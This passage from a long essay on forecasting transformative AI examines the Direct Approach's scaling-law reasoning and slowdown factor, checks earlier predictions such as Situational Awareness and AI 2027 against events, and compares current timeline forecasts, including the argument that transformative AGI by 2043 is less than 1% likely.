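Some critics had noticed the weak point at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the continued fall in the price of computing, and mentioned in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed values instead of ranges. His complaint was fair, since the original model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date that is now the typical median forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, rejected the anchors altogether. He expected researchers to find a different and cheaper route before 2050 if the existing one proved slow. His conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better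 than this reasoning, since no new route has appeared.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, proposed a method that depends much more on scaling laws. They asked how low a model's loss must go before an expert can't tell its work from a person's.

Let p be the probabilities with which human text continues from any point, and q the probabilities that the model assigns. The loss then has two parts:

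L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which is the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) over human text, and it equals the reducible loss. It is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and is trying to tell which source the text came from.

Suppose the judge begins with even odds. After each token, she multiplies her odds by p/q for that token, so the logarithm of her odds rises by L − E on average when a person wrote the text. To be 99% sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1. The number of tokens she has to read is therefore about

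k = ln 99 / (L − E)

Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats per token by the corrected fit. Dividing ln 99, which is about 4.6, by that loss gives a k of about 29. This means an ideal judge would need only about 29 tokens, or a sentence or two, to tell the model's text from human text with 99% confidence.

To last for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.00046 nats, about 340 times lower than Chinchilla's. Since the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178), reaching that level would take 340^(1/0.178) times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 10^14 times as much. That is about 10^38 FLOP, a billion times more than Epoch AI thinks a training run could use by 2030.

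But nobody reads like an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu introduce a slowdown factor S, the number of times more text a human expert needs. The formula becomes

k = S × ln 99 / (L − E)

They had no measurements of S. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which turned the method into a forecast, took its values for S from an internal poll with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The table applies the corrected Chinchilla fit to a paper of 10,000 tokens.

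| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed, in nats | Training compute needed, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0005 | 10^38 |
| 9.84 (15th percentile) | 0.0045 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 53.1 (median) | 0.024 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 290 (85th percentile) | 0.133 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The compute requirement in the bottom row is less than GPT-4 used, while the one in the second row is over a thousand times what may be feasible by 2030. Changing one guessed number therefore moves the forecast date from the past to well beyond the current decade. The requirement also depends on the constants. Barnett and Besiroglu used the original Chinchilla constants, which raise the requirement in the third row to about 2 × 10^30 by the same calculation.

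The required length is also a guess. Epoch AI's poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, anchored to the length of a scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens. The reasoning was that an AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones could probably do science, and that automating science would be transformative.

### Why the result is an upper bound

If experts can't tell a model's work from a scientist's, the model's work is presumably at least as good. But a model can be competent without imitating people. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. There may therefore be ways to reach competence that take less compute than imitation, and Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate a soft upper bound on the compute needed.

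Epoch AI adjusted the bound in two ways before using it to forecast. Some of the estimated requirements were below the compute of models that already existed, so it lowered the probability of those values and of values slightly above them. It then shrank the distance between each requirement and 10^25 FLOP by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. This moves the estimate in the right direction, because the true requirement should lie below an upper bound, but the theory doesn't determine how large the shift should be.

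With projections for spending, hardware and algorithms added, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI said the model only illustrated what extrapolation would predict and did not represent the researchers' overall views.

An upper bound is easy to confuse with a forecast. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a reader objected that the essay seemed to use an upper bound as its overall forecast. The author replied that his own estimate was centred on about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early statement of the method, had likewise put the central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35, with a hard upper limit of about 10^40.

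### Objections to the Direct Approach

In a friendly review, Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the method elegant and recommended publishing it, but wanted its conclusion stated more clearly. It is a forecast of an upper bound, he wrote, and it is conditional on the scaling laws continuing. He also questioned the assumptions behind the formula:

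- The mathematics treats language as a stationary, ergodic process, in which a long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. A text that reports a new discovery may not fit that description.
- A constant slowdown factor supposes that human judges always move in the right direction, only too slowly. But a judge who knew this could correct for it by updating faster. Real judges probably also misread some evidence as favouring the wrong side.
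- The formula supposes that certainty builds up gradually. A model might write almost perfectly and then give itself away with one rare but obvious mistake.

Sempere thought most of these simplifications were reasonable, and was least sure about the first.

The slowdown factor creates a more serious difficulty. It lowers the compute requirement because an inattentive judge is easier to fool, but fooling such a judge is also weaker evidence of competence. Suppose a model writes fluent papers in which the central idea is always slightly wrong. The error may affect only a handful of tokens out of 10,000, so it adds little to the loss, and a judge who misses 98% of the evidence could easily miss it. The argument that indistinguishable work must be competent is convincing when the model can fool an ideal judge, which requires 10^38 FLOP, but much less convincing when it can only fool the inattentive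 judge, which requires 2 × 10^28.

Another problem is that the training loss averages over human text, while the judge in the test reads the model's text, for which the relevant quantity is D(q‖p). D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) are close when p and q are close, but they can differ greatly if the model sometimes writes things that no person would. Post-training widens this difference because it rewards a model for being right or helpful instead of for resembling its training text, so a 2026 model may be easy to recognise and still be better than the people it learned from.

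Barnett and Besiroglu proposed ways to measure the slowdown factor, such as revealing text to volunteers one word at a time and recording when they become 90% sure of its source. They also suggested testing the method on chess and Go, where we know how much compute it took to reach mastery. Until someone measures the slowdown factor, the method gives the loss a clear meaning but provides little guidance about when transformative AI might arrive.

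*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's Direct Approach model with the views of participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. With the tournament's estimates of spending and algorithmic progress in place of Epoch AI's, the model still predicted transformative AI by 2070, but the participants gave that less than a 20% chance. They evidently doubted the model's link between loss and transformative ability, not only the growth of its inputs.

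### Earlier predictions against events

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gave dates for few of its predictions, but some are specific enough to check. It predicted that developers would train models with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much and Grok 4 about 1,600 times. The essay also described a hypothetical system trained on text, video and images, with a learning and planning agent on top that practises thousands of tasks, including coding. According to an editor's note added in October 2025, this is roughly what happened.

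The essay's predictions about people were less accurate. It said that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and that Google's laboratories lacked the conviction to scale. Both claims soon proved wrong. Its projected loss for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute can't be checked, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's loss on comparable text. The formula behind that projection also included no minimum loss above zero.

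Later in 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted GPT-3's test scores against its loss and extended the curves. He concluded that near-perfect scores on those tests would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. He said he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times were enough. GPT-4 used less than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and reached about 95% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 96% on a set of school science questions, so his forecast was too cautious for at least those two tests. Better training methods probably account for part of the difference, as they did for Bio Anchors.

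Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected two or three orders of magnitude of growth from compute between 2023 and 2027, and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, with further gains from giving models tools and time to think. His forecasts for compute and algorithms have held up well. Annual growth of fivefold in compute and threefold in efficiency comes to 4.7 orders of magnitude in four years. He also expected the largest clusters to reach about a million H100 equivalents around 2026, and Colossus 2 has 1.5 million.

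His inference from the count is much less secure. He reasoned that GPT-2 had been like a preschool child and GPT-4 like a good high-school student, so another jump of the same size could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027. But each equal jump in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, the five orders of magnitude leading up to GPT-4's compute lower the loss by about 0.56 nats, while the next five lower it by only about 0.07. The smaller fall may still matter more if, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues, the last improvements are the most valuable, but the comparison with a growing child can't show whether they are. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, though his deadline is a year away.

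In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to superhuman programming would become about 35, putting the milestone in early 2028. This rough conversion ignores the scenario's acceleration from automated research. Even if *AI 2027* is off by a year over three years, it seems likely to be far closer than Bio Anchors.

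Cotra has also scored her shorter-range predictions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she publishes, her 2025 predictions were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She decided within weeks that her 2026 forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

On inputs and standard tests, scaling-based forecasts made in 2020 were mostly too cautious, while the most aggressive recent scenario predicted progress that was too fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models, lost support in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026. The underlying progress was much steadier than these changes in opinion. The forecasts' predictions of transformative AI have not yet been tested, because even the earliest predicted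 dates are only now arriving.

### The present spread

The following forecasts use different milestones, and some are several years old.

| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI": matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median mid-2028 |
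| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Epoch AI essay, 2023 | Transformative AI | 47% before 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
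| Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, 2023 | AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, already deployed at scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the simplest argument for an early date. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he and his co-founders were among the first to track scaling laws, and that AI's abilities have risen steadily while the public has swung between excitement and disappointment. He argued that if the trend continues, AI can't be more than a few years from surpassing people at almost everything, but he acknowledged that the trend might not continue. Ten years of successful extrapolation is real evidence for steps 1 and 3. It is weaker evidence for step 4, because a steady trend can't show how far away the target is unless someone has placed the target on the same scale.

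Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 looks too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praises the company for making a prediction at all, but gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. By August 2026, Claude's role in Anthropic's research was still well short of what the company had predicted.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, chose a narrower milestone. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. The project's original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so it fills the gap in step 4 with recent measurements instead of the brain or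 a hypothetical judge. The model is therefore subject to all the uncertainty about whether METR's tasks represent real work. An automated coder would also not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense until it had sped up the rest of research, and step 6 depends on that happening quickly.

The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can matter. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the wording was changed from every task to every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view, and that neither date deserves much weight.

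The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the implied probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The institute's superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also has an easier milestone for "weakly general" AI, which includes exploring most of the first level of an old video game. Its forecasters expect AI to reach this milestone in August 2028, four years before the one that requires a robot.

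### The case for less than one per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave the most detailed argument for a very low probability. (Sanders worked at OpenAI, though he was writing in a personal capacity.) They multiplied the probabilities of ten events, each conditional on the ones before it:

- Researchers invent the necessary algorithms: 60%.
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do: 40%.
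- The cost of running the AI falls below $25 an hour for work equivalent to a person's: 16%.
- Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale: 60%.
- Production of chips and power expands massively: 46%.
- The world avoids derailment by regulation (70%), delay that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%).

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a small number, but reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes and that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Even if nothing derailed progress, their estimate would be only about 1%.

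The forecast depends heavily on its definition. Robots and deployment at scale belong in a forecast of AI that does nearly all human jobs, but Cotra's automated AI researchers need neither. The cost estimate is more questionable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and writes 100 tokens a second performs about 2 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about six orders of magnitude below their figure for the brain and outside their 80% range. If a model of roughly this kind can do the work, their third step is easy. If it can't, it will be because it lacks some ability, and the disagreement is again about step 4.

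*Pathways to short TAI timelines* takes the opposite approach, treating several separate routes as a reason for more confidence. Both approaches can mislead. A long list of requirements makes an event look too unlikely if meeting one would make the others much easier. Counting routes overstates the chance of success if the same obstacle blocks them all. Missing judgment or slow learning, for example, would hold back both scaling and automated research.

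Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argued for a 47% chance before the same year, 2043, and treated the supply of useful compute as the most important cause of progress. Its estimate is more than a hundred times the 0.4% estimate. New data on compute couldn't close the gap, because the two sides also disagree about what AI must be able to do and whether it must be widely used.

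### Which steps the forecasters dispute

Almost none of these forecasters reject step 1. Amodei and the AI Futures Project accept steps 1 and 3, expect the remaining distance in step 4 to be short, and think that AI's help with research could make up for slower growth in the inputs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt step 4 and add requirements for cost, robots and political stability. The XPT participants also seem to doubt step 4. LeCun and Tsvi reject it outright, for the reasons given earlier, while Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of delay depends on step 5. The surveys don't cover which step respondents doubt, so their medians don't show whether the typical expert is sceptical about abilities, inputs, or how fast the economy would change.

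None of the forecasts in this section relies on step 2, so Cotra's anchors, the Direct Approach, Aschenbrenner's count and the AI Futures model would all give the same dates if the lottery ticket hypothesis were false.
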